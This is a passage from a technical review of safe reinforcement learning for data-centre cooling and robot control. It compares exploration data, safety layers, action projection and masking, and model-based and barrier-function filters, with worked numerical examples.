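The model trained on data from random exploration had the lowest cost in every group. The model trained on historical records cost 7% more overall and had the largest steady-state error, meaning that readings were off target more often once the floor had settled.

Lazic and colleagues give two explanations for why the historical records were weak. The old loops kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset above the water temperature, so a model could learn that offset instead of the valve's effect. Where readings hardly changed, a model could also learn to predict no change. The hand-worked room showed similar failures.

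The third model's results show that a wider range of commands is not enough either. Its data covered a wider range than the historical records, yet its controller was the most expensive. It kept readings near their targets slightly more often than the others, but cost about 27% more than the exploratory model's controller. Warmer water explains little of this difference. Reweighting its costs to match the conditions in the exploratory model's test lowers the average only from 140.4 to about 137. A controller that always acts on its current estimate can remain stuck with a wrong model, because its actions never test the alternatives.

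The advantage over historical records is less certain. Before the restriction to data near the targets, the average costs were 115.9, 116.6 and 139.9, so the first two controllers cost almost the same. Lazic and colleagues caution that these averages are not directly comparable, because conditions and steady-state errors differed. But the restriction also selects data by how well each controller performed, and each test lasted only about a day. The stronger evidence against the historical records is that the controller trained on them had 56 times as much data, yet kept less closely to its targets and was no cheaper.

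### One day against the existing controllers

To compare the learned controller with the PID loops, the team gave it the same kind of target, a fixed offset above the water temperature. The learned controller ran for one day, and the PID data covered a week. Near the targets, the average cost was 116.7 for the learned controller and 142.2 for the loops. The loops had a lower average cost when the water was cool and the load light, at 95.3 against 106.4. With warm water and a heavy load, their average cost was 187.8, against 128.7 for the learned controller.

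Those figures imply a 17.9% reduction in the quadratic objective, which only approximates the bill. In money, the learned controller cost 94% as much as the loops, and a version that controlled the cold aisles directly cost 90.7% as much. Lazic and colleagues attribute part of the second version's estimated saving of about 9% to running at slightly higher temperatures and pressures. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) cites the experiment as a 17.9% cost reduction, which matches the objective but overstates the saving in money.

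The trial lasted only one day, but the equipment has to work through heat waves and failures. Grouping the data by load and water temperature, as the team did, doesn't show how the controller would handle conditions that did not occur that day.

### When the historical range is not safe

The fixed range made exploration acceptable because every individual command had a precedent. An operator could allow three hours of random fan speeds knowing that no fan would stop and no valve would jump from closed to fully open. Varying the commands randomly within that range made it possible to distinguish the effect of each command from the effect of the load.

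The same separation creates the main risk, because a range for each command doesn't show which commands are safe together, or at which load. Suppose the historical range for a fan is 30% to 70%, but the old controller used 30% only when the servers were quiet. The random walk ignores the load, so it can set the fan to 30% when every server is busy. That combination may never have occurred, even though the fan speed and the load each appear in the records.

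Having many units makes a local shortage of air unlikely, though still possible. In the model, the temperature at a rack depends directly on the fans of up to six nearby units. If six fans vary independently between 30% and 70%, their average speed has a standard deviation of about 5 points and stays between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. This averaging offers no protection if even the average speed is too low for a new load.

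A conference reviewer of the paper by Lazic and colleagues asked whether safety during exploration depended only on the size of the control steps, or whether the team also monitored temperatures at critical points. The published method lists only limits on the commands. Operators may well have watched the floor and been ready to step in, in which case part of the safety came from them rather than from the range.

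The tests covered loads of roughly 65% to 85% of the maximum and water temperatures near 20 to 21 °C. The results don't show that the same range would have been safe at full load or with much warmer water. Lazic and colleagues acknowledge that rare conditions or gradual drift may require further exploration in long-term use, but they don't address this problem. Any such exploration would happen in the conditions where there is least reason to trust the historical range.

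A historical range can also be too narrow. Jadhav and Liu modelled the liquid cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory whose waste heat varies between 8 and 28 MW. Its pumps run at nearly fixed settings, about 200 kg/s in winter and 350 to 400 kg/s in summer. According to the model, this is 2.9 times the minimum thermally safe flow. Bounds copied from those records would exclude many cheaper settings.

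The rate limit reduced savings much less in their study. Choosing the best flow and water temperature saved 30.1% of the cooling energy in simulation, and 27.8% when they limited how fast the equipment could change. The model was built for steady operation, so the result is weak evidence of whether a rate-limited pump could keep up with a sudden rise in heat.

### Learned cooling control since 2018

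Much of the exploration has since moved from the server floor into simulators. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) says the company considered a policy learned online too risky. Its learner starts from recorded conditions and tries different airflow settings in a physics-based simulator, which can also generate weather and loads that the records lack. Meta put the resulting policy in direct control of airflow at one data-centre region in 2021. It reports that fan energy fell by 20% and water use by 4% on average, while temperatures stayed within specification.

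A simulator can test unfamiliar heat loads without risk to servers, but its predictions for those loads also need checking. Zhang and colleagues use a digital twin, a simulation calibrated against measurements from the real plant. During operation, their design would simulate each proposed action and replace it if the simulation predicted a violation. The 2018 controller lacked this check on temperatures. In an evaluation inside the twin, their best policy kept server inlet air between 18 and 27 °C throughout and reduced energy use by 4.09%. A few groups have returned to testing in live plants, and *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports 2,000 hours of production experiments with policies learned from operating records.

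Cooling equipment has also changed. According to Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), most of the company's newest AI data centres circulate liquid through the server hardware in a sealed loop. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes the company's Rubin hardware as entirely liquid-cooled, with no fans. Safe ranges for the fans and valves of an air-cooled floor don't apply to a liquid-cooled plant, and a newly built plant has no operating history to base new ranges on.

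Heat loads also change faster. Phaidra (2026), which sells cooling control, says that thousands of processors can go from idle to maximum power within seconds, while conventional loops take three to five minutes to respond. The 2018 planner assumed a constant load, and a fan limited to 5 points per 30-second step would need four minutes to go from 30% to 70%. *Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) says that if a predictive controller in an AI data centre makes no allowance for uncertainty, even a small prediction error can cause an immediate violation when an operator cuts back cooling.

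Phaidra says its learned controller reads the power drawn by the racks and adjusts the cooling before the heat reaches the coolant sensors. It reports that this reduced temperature overshoot in live tests by 75% to 80% compared with well-tuned PID loops. FLUIX AI (2026), another vendor, describes a system that controlled a data centre in Tennessee for several months within limits set by the operators, without breaching its service requirements. Both accounts are press releases, and FLUIX AI's energy saving figure is modelled.

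Independent field evidence is still scarce. In *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026) reviewed 28 studies of control and found that 18 had tested their methods only in simulation, while five had tested them on physical hardware or in a production facility. They classified the studies only from their abstracts, so the exact counts may be off.

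## The safety layer: correcting each action with a model learned from logs

The controller on Google's server floor had fixed limits on its commands but only targets for its temperatures. In the same year, *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to limit the temperatures too, without an engineer having to model the room's physics. A network learns from logged data how each command changes a measured quantity, and a short calculation then corrects any command that would push the quantity over its limit. The team named data-centre cooling as one intended use but tested the method only in simulation.

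### A one-step model and its correction

Dalal and colleagues call the limited quantity a safety signal. Let $c(s)$ be its current value and $C$ its limit. A neural network reads the state and outputs a vector $g(s)$ with one number per command, and the model predicts the next value of the signal as

$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a.$$

Each entry of $g(s)$ is a sensitivity, the change in the signal per unit of the corresponding command. The sensitivities can vary from state to state, but within one state the prediction is linear in the action. The learner trains the network on logged steps $(s, a, s')$ by minimising the squared difference between the predicted and recorded signal. If there are several limits, each signal gets its own network.

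Because the model covers only one step, the learner does not need a mathematical description of the behaviour policy. Dalal and colleagues consider this a main advantage, since people or complicated software usually run such plants, and their decisions are hard to write as a formula.

The safety layer sits between the policy and the plant. When the policy proposes an action $\mu$, the layer finds the closest action with an acceptable prediction:

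$$\min_a\ \tfrac12\lVert a-\mu\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad c(s)+g(s)^\top a \le C.$$

If the proposal meets the limit, it passes through unchanged. Otherwise the closest acceptable action lies exactly on the limit, and the shortest path to it runs along $g$, the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. So $a^* = \mu - \lambda g$ for some positive $\lambda$. Inserting this into $c + g^\top a = C$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives

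$$\lambda = \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{c(s)+g(s)^\top\mu-C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\Big), \qquad a^*=\mu-\lambda\, g(s).$$

The numerator is the predicted excess over the limit, and $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. The calculation takes about three lines of code.

Suppose a controller for a server room sets two commands from 0 to 1: how much deferrable computing work to start, and how far to open a cooling valve. The room is at 26.5 °C, the limit is 27 °C, and the sensitivities are $(1, -2)$. The policy proposes $(0.9, 0.1)$. Then:

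- the predicted temperature is $26.5 + 0.9 - 0.2 = 27.2$ °C;
- the multiplier is $\lambda = 0.2/(1^2+2^2) = 0.04$;
- the corrected action is $(0.9, 0.1) - 0.04\,(1,-2) = (0.86, 0.18)$.

The new prediction is exactly 27.0 °C. The valve moves twice as far as the workload because it has twice the effect.

The formula doesn't account for limits on the commands. If the operator caps the valve at 0.15, clipping the corrected action gives $(0.86, 0.15)$, and the predicted temperature is 27.06 °C. The closest action that satisfies both limits is $(0.80, 0.15)$, but the formula doesn't produce it because it handles only one active limit. With several signals, Dalal and colleagues compute a multiplier for each and apply only the largest. This is correct if at most one limit is active at a time. Otherwise the program has to try each combination of active limits or run a numerical solver at every step.

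As written, the model also has no term for changes that happen regardless of the action. At zero action it predicts no change in the signal, which is right for a ball whose velocity is the action but wrong for a room full of running servers. In the hand-worked room, with a constant load of 1 and logged cooling spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best-fitting sensitivity is −0.5, although the true effect of cooling is −2. At 27 °C the layer would let the policy switch off the cooling, and the room would warm to 28 °C. Adding a learned constant to the prediction fixes this without complicating the correction, as long as the data can separate the constant from the effect of cooling.

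### Four simulated tasks

In two of the tasks, one in one dimension and one in three, the policy sets a ball's velocity so that it follows a target that jumps to a new place every two seconds. In the other two, the policy fires a spaceship's thrusters to reach a fixed target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. Crossing a boundary ends the episode, which is a single run of the task. The safety signals are the distances to the boundaries.

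For each task, the team ran 1,000 episodes of random actions and trained the sensitivity networks on the results. One hidden layer of ten neurons was enough. The team then used DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, to train policies in three versions: without protection, with reward shaping (a penalty for coming within a chosen margin of a boundary), and with the safety layer. The team ran an evaluation episode after each training episode and counted how many evaluations ended in a violation.

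| Version | Violations in evaluation episodes | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DDPG | Many in every task | Reasonable in the one-dimensional ball task; failed in both spaceship tasks |
| DDPG with reward shaping | Many in every task, at each of six margins | Better than plain DDPG with the ball; strongly negative returns with the spaceship |
| DDPG with the safety layer | None, in all ten runs of each task | Fastest in all four tasks |

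Dalal and colleagues plot the counts for the first two versions but do not state totals. They report that violations ended a significant portion of the episodes at every penalty margin, and that the best margin varied by task.

The rules of the tasks explain part of the difference in learning. The spaceship earns its reward only at the target, and without the safety layer it usually hit a wall and had to start again before getting there. The layer let it keep exploring until it found the target. The layer's advantage would be smaller in a task that continued after a violation.

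The zero counts also exclude any violations during pretraining. Each of the 1,000 random episodes ended if the ball or spaceship crossed a boundary, so collecting the data could cause violations. Dalal and colleagues compare this to industrial practice, where a conservative fallback controller takes over near a limit. The counts don't prove that the layer will always work, either. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues class it as a probabilistic method, which can occasionally miss an unsafe action.

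### What the logs have to contain

The method relies on four assumptions:

| Assumption | In the simulated tasks | With a narrow batch from a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Actions affect the signal within one step or a few | The ball responds at once, and the spaceship soon after | Depends on the plant; slow temperatures may hardly respond in one step |
| At most one limit is active | Usually only one wall is close | Depends on the plant; a limit on a command can be a second active limit |
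| The limit includes slack for inertia | Correction starts 0.1 from the edge of a box of width 1, or 0.05 from a wall | Few records near the limit to show how much slack is enough |
| The logged actions vary | A new random action at each decision | Usually false |

The first assumption matters because the correction divides by the sensitivity. If one step of full cooling lowers the temperature by 0.1 degree, removing a predicted excess of 0.2 degree would take 2 extra units of cooling, but the valve only opens from 0 to 1.

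Slack can make up for a slow response, but it may have to be large. In the room example worked by hand, with a rate limit, the highest safe temperature fell as low as 22.1 °C, so a single reduced limit that covers every case would have to be 4.9 degrees below the real one. An engineer could calculate that figure because the dynamics were known, but might not be able to find it from records of a room that stayed near its setpoint.

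The assumption that actions are varied is the hardest to meet with records from ordinary operation. Dalal and colleagues also tested collecting data by having the agent draw one random action per episode and repeat it at every step. The networks predicted this data more accurately, but the safety layer performed worse. So a low error on held-out records is not evidence that the layer will correct actions well, even in a simple simulated task.

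A narrow batch can even give a sensitivity the wrong sign. Suppose the room's log shows cooling always set to 0.6 during busy periods, when the load is 1.4. The room then warms by $1.4 - 1.2 = 0.2$ degree per step, and the sensitivity that fits these records is $0.2/0.6 = 1/3$, which means that cooling heats the room in the model. If the policy proposes 0.6 again at 26.9 °C, the model predicts 27.1 °C and the layer cuts cooling to 0.3. The room reaches 27.7 °C, whereas the original proposal would have taken it to 27.1 °C.

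A learned constant would not solve this problem because, as in the earlier example, records at a single setting can't separate the constant from the effect of cooling. Requiring the sensitivity to be negative would rule out the reversed correction but leave the size of the effect unknown.

Dalal and colleagues use purely random data to show that the method works without knowledge of the behaviour policy. But random actions are unusually informative, and an operator is unlikely to have a log of them. The paper leaves the types of data found in real applications to future work. The three hours of random commands on Google's floor come closer to what the method needs.

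### Clipping, squashing, masking and replacement

The safety layer is a form of projection, which moves a forbidden action to the closest permitted one. When each command has its own fixed range, projection is the same as clipping.

Squashing builds the range into the policy with the tanh function, which Google's planner used for its rate limit. For a fan that may run between 30% and 70%, the network can output any number $z$, and the program sends $50 + 20\tanh(z)$. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the usual treatment of such ranges in deep reinforcement learning. Squashing can't enforce a limit that involves several commands together, such as a cap on the total power of a robot's joints.

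Masking prevents the policy from choosing a forbidden action. With a finite list of actions, the program sets the probability of each forbidden one to zero and scales up the other probabilities. With continuous actions, it can rescale the policy's whole output range to fit the permitted range. Replacement is simpler. If the proposed action fails the check, the program sends one that passes, either a fixed safe default or a random permitted action.

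In the room example worked by hand, at 26 °C, the one-step rule requires cooling of at least 0.25, so the permitted range is 0.25 to 1.

| Policy's proposal | Projection | Masking by rescaling | Replacement with full cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.325 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Masking can change even a proposed action that is already safe, because it remaps the policy's outputs onto the set of permitted actions. It also requires knowing that whole set, whereas replacement needs only a way to check whether an action is safe and one safe action to substitute.

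Krasowski and colleagues compared projection, masking and replacement on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. They checked actions with a known model and an invariant set, so the limits provably held, and no protected run violated them. The unprotected policies violated the limits during training, even after their performance had levelled off. On the quadrotor, replacement with random safe actions earned the highest average reward and intervened least often.

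Projection worked less well for them. Small numerical errors sometimes left the solver without a solution. Projection also puts the action on the edge of the permitted set, which often leaves fewer safe actions at the next step, so a few bad proposals in a row could leave almost none. They suggest that future methods project to a point some distance inside the set.

The masking in that study could handle only ranges centred on the middle of the full range. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, extended it to more general shapes. Their ray mask shrinks each action towards the centre of the permitted set. Their generator mask has the policy choose weights between −1 and 1 for a fixed number of directions, and any combination of these weights gives a permitted action. The table shows average returns per episode, where higher is better:

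| Task | Permitted share of the action space | PPO without a mask | Random replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal behind an obstacle | 70% | −71.0 | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 |
| Walking robot with a power limit | About 8% | 1.2 | 234.9 | 1,941.8 | 1,443.6 |

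On the quadrotors, masking and replacement did about equally well, but masking was far better on the other two tasks. The better masks are a likely reason this differs from the earlier finding that replacement works best. The walking robot results exaggerate the benefit over unmasked PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, because episodes ended whenever an action broke the power limit. PPO with no power limit scored slightly higher than the ray mask, but the limit would have forbidden nearly all of its actions.

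Masking takes extra computation. For the walking robot, the generator mask took 1.6 times as long as plain PPO, the ray mask 2.7 times and replacement 2.5 times. A third mask, which removes the forbidden part of the policy's probability distribution, was about 170 times slower, so Stolz and colleagues did not evaluate it on that robot. All three masks need the permitted set to be a single piece without holes. Finding that set is often the hardest part, especially when it depends on the state.

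### Lost gradients at the limit

Many of these algorithms train an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which estimates the value function. Training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate, so it requires the gradient, the rate at which the estimate changes with the actor's output.

Clipping can reduce that gradient to zero. If the ceiling for a fan is 70%, proposals of 75% and 90% are both clipped to 70% and earn the same reward. A small change to either proposal leaves the reward unchanged, so the actor may keep proposing 90% even when 60% would be better. Squashing weakens the gradient but doesn't remove it. At $z = 3$ the fan runs at 69.9%, and its speed responds to a change in $z$ only about a hundredth as strongly as at $z = 0$.

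With several commands, projection removes only part of the gradient. In the room with two commands, the corrected action changes with the proposal according to the matrix

$$I-\frac{gg^\top}{g^\top g}=\begin{bmatrix}0.8&0.4\\0.4&0.2\end{bmatrix}.$$

Its determinant is zero. The correction removes any change to the proposal in the direction $(1,-2)$ but fully preserves a change along the limit, in the direction $(2, 1)$. The actor can still learn which point on the limit is best, but it gets no information about how far its proposal exceeded the limit.

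Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this effect action aliasing, because many unsafe proposals become the same safe action. They compare two ways of including the projection in training. A designer can treat it as part of the environment, so that the critic learns the value of each proposal after correction, or make it the last layer of the policy, so that training passes the gradient through the matrix above. Under mild assumptions, the best achievable value is the same either way. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the projection was part of the policy, but with suitable remedies that arrangement could match or beat the other.

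The most common remedy is a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and the corrected action, which is about 0.09 in the two-command example. The penalty gives proposals far over the limit a lower score than proposals just over it, which restores the missing direction. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which proportional penalties often did better than constant penalties or none, and a 2025 study that confirmed this on real quadrotors.

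Another remedy is to move a forbidden action towards a chosen point inside the permitted set, instead of to the closest permitted action, so that proposals in different directions from that point stay distinct. In tests by Kasaura and colleagues, such mappings performed about as well as projection inside the policy and took much less time. Projection remains the most common choice, according to *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025), despite the risk of zero gradients.

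### Recording the proposed or the executed action

When a filter changes 0.1 to 0.25, the learner can store either number alongside the result. The executed action is what caused the next state, so storing it may seem obviously right. But storing it can seriously harm learning, as Kasaura and colleagues found with a standard algorithm called TD3 on simulated robots. The table gives average rewards over ten runs for some of their tasks:

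| Robot and limit | Critic trained on executed actions | Critic trained on proposed actions | Proposed actions, with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm, combined torque | −4.7 | 17.8 | 19.7 |
| Running robot, total power | 6,062 | 8,255 | 8,475 |
| Hopping robot, power and torque | 987 | 3,179 | 3,261 |
| Walking robot, power and torque | 856 | 3,959 | 4,102 |

With looser limits on the arm, the first two versions scored about the same. The failures occurred because the critic in the first version was trained only on permitted actions, but training updated the actor using the critic's gradient at the original proposals, which were often forbidden and so absent from the critic's data. Fujimoto and colleagues described this extrapolation error for fixed batches, but here it arose even though the learner could collect new data.

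Krasowski and colleagues got partly different results on their quadrotor, where storing the executed action helped when they used projection but hurt when they used replacement. They suggest that replacement changes actions more, so the stored action is less likely to be one that the policy would have chosen. This especially affects on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which assume that their data come from the current policy. Storing the proposed action and adding a penalty gave the highest reward with both methods, which agrees with Kasaura and colleagues. However, a badly chosen penalty can lead the policy to avoid corrections at the expense of the task.

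Recording executed actions can also work if training evaluates the critic only at corrected actions. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records only projected actions. During training, it projects every action before the critic evaluates it, then passes the gradient back through the projection. Kasaura and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on the two-joint arm. It scored 19.1, compared with −4.7 for the mismatched version, but was much slower to train.

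A learner with a fixed batch of plant records has less choice, because the records usually hold only the command that reached the equipment, after any limiter or operator had changed it, and not the original proposal. A critic trained on such records should therefore evaluate new actions only after the same limits have been applied. That removes the mismatch at the limits, but the critic still has no data on permitted actions that the old controller never used. Krasowski and colleagues note that a safety check can also protect a policy trained offline once it is in service, but they leave specific advice on combining the two to future experiments.

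## Robots and test rigs: state limits with a proof

The safety layer had no violations in its evaluation runs, but there was no proof that later runs would also be safe. Three later designs for robots and laboratory equipment come with a mathematical argument that the state will stay within its limit. One needs a bound on how far the system departs from a simple approximation, another needs a full mathematical model, and the third fits a probabilistic model to recorded data.

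### A policy that turns back near the limit

Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *POLICEd RL*, build the limit into the policy itself, so no filter has to correct its actions afterwards. The limit has the form $Cs \le d$, where $s$ is the list of state variables and $C$ is a list of weights. A temperature limit of 27 °C has this form, with a weight of 1 on the temperature and 0 on everything else. Just below the limit lies a buffer of width $r$:

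$$\mathcal{B} = \{s \in \mathcal{S} : d-r \le Cs \le d\},$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the range of states that the designer considers. The state has to pass through the buffer to reach the limit. If $Cs$ never increases inside the buffer, the limit holds.

Checking this for an ordinary network would require testing many points throughout the buffer. Bouvier and colleagues force the network to be affine there, so each command is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. A network with standard ReLU units already consists of affine pieces. During training, POLICE, an existing algorithm, adds a bias to each layer so that the whole buffer falls within one piece. The finished network takes no longer to run than an ordinary one.

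The system itself does not have to be affine. The designer needs a number $\varepsilon$ such that some affine model predicts the rate of change of $Cs$ to within $\varepsilon$, for every state in the buffer and every permitted action. If $f(s,a)$ is the true rate of change of the state and $\mu$ is the policy, the theorem requires

$$C f(v, \mu(v)) \le -2\varepsilon \quad \text{at every corner } v \text{ of the buffer}.$$

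Then no trajectory that starts below the limit and remains in $\mathcal{S}$ ever reaches the limit.

A version of the server room example shows why the corners are enough. Suppose the state consists of the temperature and a measured heat load between 0.5 and 1.5, the buffer runs from 25.5 to 27 °C, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 degree per step. The buffer is then a rectangle with four corners.

1. At each corner, the real temperature falls by at least 0.2 degree per step.
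2. The affine model is off by at most 0.1, so it predicts a fall of at least 0.1 at each corner.
3. The policy and the model are both affine, so the predicted change at any point in the rectangle is a weighted average of the predictions at the corners. It is also a fall of at least 0.1.
4. The real change differs from that prediction by at most 0.1, so the temperature does not rise anywhere in the buffer.

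An unrestricted network could give the right commands at all four corners and still switch the cooling off at 26.2 °C.

When a controller acts in discrete steps, the state could also jump over the buffer. Bouvier and colleagues therefore require the buffer to be at least as wide as the most the state can increase in one step. With the cooling off at peak load, the room warms by 1.5 degrees per step, so this buffer is just wide enough.

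The number of corners doubles with each added variable, but it stays manageable for more variables than the number of grid points does. If the limit concerns one of ten variables and each has its own fixed range, the buffer has 1,024 corners, compared with $10^{20}$ points in the grid for the same number of variables.

### What the corner test needs to know

Bouvier and colleagues call the system a black box because the designer does not need its equations. The designer must still be able to evaluate how it responds to chosen states and actions, in a simulator or on the robot. The theorem also assumes that the response is deterministic and that the evaluated system matches the real one.

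The designer can estimate $\varepsilon$ from data. An overestimate is safe but makes the corner condition harder to meet, while an underestimate invalidates the proof. Sampling tends to underestimate $\varepsilon$, because the largest error that an affine model makes on a sample of points can't exceed its largest error over the whole buffer, so the designer has to add a margin.

Ordinary plant records are a poor basis for this test. Two of the room's four corners are at 27 °C, and $\varepsilon$ has to cover every permitted action, but a log from a room that stayed near 24 °C contains no evidence about either. If the heat load rises to 1.6, the state also leaves the range $\mathcal{S}$ and the theorem no longer applies.

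The guarantee also holds only after training, once the policy meets the condition at every corner. Bouvier and colleagues show how to check before training whether any such policy exists, by solving a linear problem.

POLICEd RL requires the action to affect the limited quantity directly, which means the quantity must have a relative degree of 1. The relative degree is the number of times one must differentiate a quantity before the action appears in the resulting expression. A limit on position has relative degree 1 if the controller sets a robot's velocity, and 2 if it sets the acceleration. The room with a rate limit has degree 2, because the controller sets the change in cooling. At 27 °C with a last command of 0.3 and peak load, the temperature rises whatever the policy does next, so no policy can pass the test at that corner. The same team's follow-up, *Learning to Provably Satisfy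 High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (2024), uses the affine region to slow the system down before it reaches the limit. It extends the proof to higher degrees, again for deterministic systems, and tests the method on simulations of a pendulum and a space shuttle landing.

Bouvier and colleagues tested the original method in simulation on an inverted pendulum and a robotic arm with seven degrees of freedom. They report that on the arm, POLICEd RL satisfied the constraint better than every method they compared it with and also earned more reward, which supports the claim that the affine buffer does not ruin performance. But a simulator can reset the arm to any corner and repeat its response exactly, both of which are harder with a real arm that has friction, wear and changing loads.

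### Computing every safe action in advance

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) tested their design on physical hardware. Before learning begins, a model-predictive controller uses a mathematical model of the system to compute the feasible state-action space, the set of all safe pairs of a state and an action. A pair is unsafe if it breaks a limit or takes the system past what they call a "point of no return", after which no action can prevent a violation. During training and in service, a filter projects each proposed action onto the safe set.

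In the room with a rate limit, a small part of this set looks as follows, for a last command of 0.3:

| Next cooling command | Safe at temperatures up to (°C) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23.4 |
| 0.3 | 24.5 |
| 0.4 | 25.4 |

If the room is at 25 °C and the policy proposes 0.2, the filter sends 0.35, the smallest command that leaves time to build up enough cooling. The one-step rule would have accepted 0.2. The proof is the same as for an invariant set, because every safe state-action pair leads to a state that also has a safe action.

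The guarantee holds only for the model. Suppose the cooling coil has become dirty and full cooling removes 1.8 degrees per step instead of 2. At 25.4 °C and peak load, after a command of 0.3, the only command the set permits is 0.4. The model predicts 26.1 °C, but the room reaches 26.18 °C, where the set permits no action after a command of 0.4. Even if the program then increases cooling as fast as it can, the room peaks at 27.5 °C. The 10% error in the model's cooling rate breaks the guarantee even though the filter calculates everything correctly.

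As before, an engineer can restore the guarantee by keeping only the pairs that are safe for every plausible cooling effect, which makes the set smaller.

Schäfer and colleagues tested the learner on a nonlinear laboratory rig with one degree of freedom, and report that it explored successfully and that its policy converged. This is better evidence than a simulation, because a real rig can behave differently from the model. But a single joint is one of the easiest machines to model accurately, and successful runs test only the parts of the safe set that the learner visited.

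The method may be hard to extend to larger machines. With 100 grid points per variable, a joint's position, velocity and command give a million combinations. An arm with seven joints has 14 state variables and seven commands, which give $10^{42}$ combinations. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) avoids the grid by planning ahead while the system runs, like the planning filter in the hand-worked room example, but the filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Schäfer and colleagues argue that this often takes too long for fast control loops. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) compromises by using a predictive controller to set safe bounds on the commands during training, then a filter that needs less computation in service. All of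 these methods need an accurate model, or one whose error the engineer can bound.

### Barrier functions and the margin for model error

In the hand-worked room, the control barrier function was $27 - T$, and the filter limited how much of that gap one step could use up. For any such function $h(s)$, which is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it, some permitted action in every safe state must satisfy

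$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

If the controller always chooses such an action, then $h(s_t) \ge (1-\alpha)^t h(s_0)$, which can never become negative.

To check the condition, the controller has to predict $s_{t+1}$. *CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) learns the prediction offline from a million recorded steps. It trains several networks, and each gives a normal distribution for the change in the state, with mean $f(s) + g(s)a$ and standard deviation $\sigma(s)$. Because the mean is linear in the action, as in the safety layer's model, the correction stays quick to compute. Unlike that model, it also includes a term, $f(s)$, for changes that happen regardless of the action.

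The filter uses the average of the networks' predictions and adds a margin of $p$ standard deviations. For the room, with a predicted temperature $\hat T_{t+1}$, the tightened condition is

$$27 - (\hat T_{t+1} + p\,\sigma) \ge (1-\alpha)(27 - T_t).$$

At 26 °C and peak load, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $p = 2$, the required cooling is $0.5 + \sigma$:

| Standard deviation of the prediction (°C) | Cooling required |
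|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.1, more than the unit can deliver |

The general formula in the paper subtracts the margin from the predicted state before applying $h$. This is cautious for a lower limit but would loosen an upper limit such as 27 °C, where the margin has to be added instead. The sign also matters in the team's own tests, because a cap on a robot's speed is an upper limit.

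When no action meets the condition, the program allows a shortfall $\epsilon$ and penalises it heavily. In the last row of the table, full cooling leaves a shortfall of 0.2. If the shortfall never exceeds $\epsilon$, the condition still keeps $h$ above $-\epsilon/\alpha$, which here means a temperature of at most 27.4 °C. So if the margin is too wide, the filter can enforce a looser limit than the original.

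Narava and colleagues then trained policies online for a million steps on three simulated walking and running robots, with the filter correcting each action. A second network learned to anticipate the corrections, so the policies' actions needed less correction from the filter. Over five random seeds, the method had substantially fewer violations than three standard algorithms that use soft constraints. One of those, a Lagrangian version of TRPO, earned more reward on two of the robots by exceeding the speed limit more often.

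But some violations remained, and the team did not compare the filter with other methods that enforce hard constraints. They also proved no new theorem and relied on the standard result for barrier functions, which requires the inequality to hold for the real robot, not just the fitted model.

### Known models and models fitted to a batch

For a known model, an engineer can often bound the error without relying on the data, for example by using the manufacturer's tolerance on the cooling unit. If the bound is right, the limit holds at every step. When the model is learned from a batch of data, the estimate of its error also comes from data, so the limit holds only with some probability, and only where that estimate is valid.

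The probability in the margin applies to a single step. If the errors are normal, a 99% chance that one prediction stays within the margin requires a $p$ of about 2.3. A 99% chance that all 288 predictions in a day stay within it requires a $p$ of about 4.0, calculated by adding up the risks of the individual steps. A margin that wide depends on extreme errors, which are rare in any data set and may not follow a normal distribution.

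The uncertainty estimate in this design has a more serious weakness. The value $\sigma$ is the average of the noise levels that the individual networks predict, and does not include the disagreement between the networks. Suppose one network predicts 26.0 °C, another predicts 27.0 °C, and each has a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. The filter uses a prediction of 26.5 °C with a margin of 0.2 °C. Including the disagreement would give a standard deviation of about 0.51 °C and a margin of about 1.0 °C.

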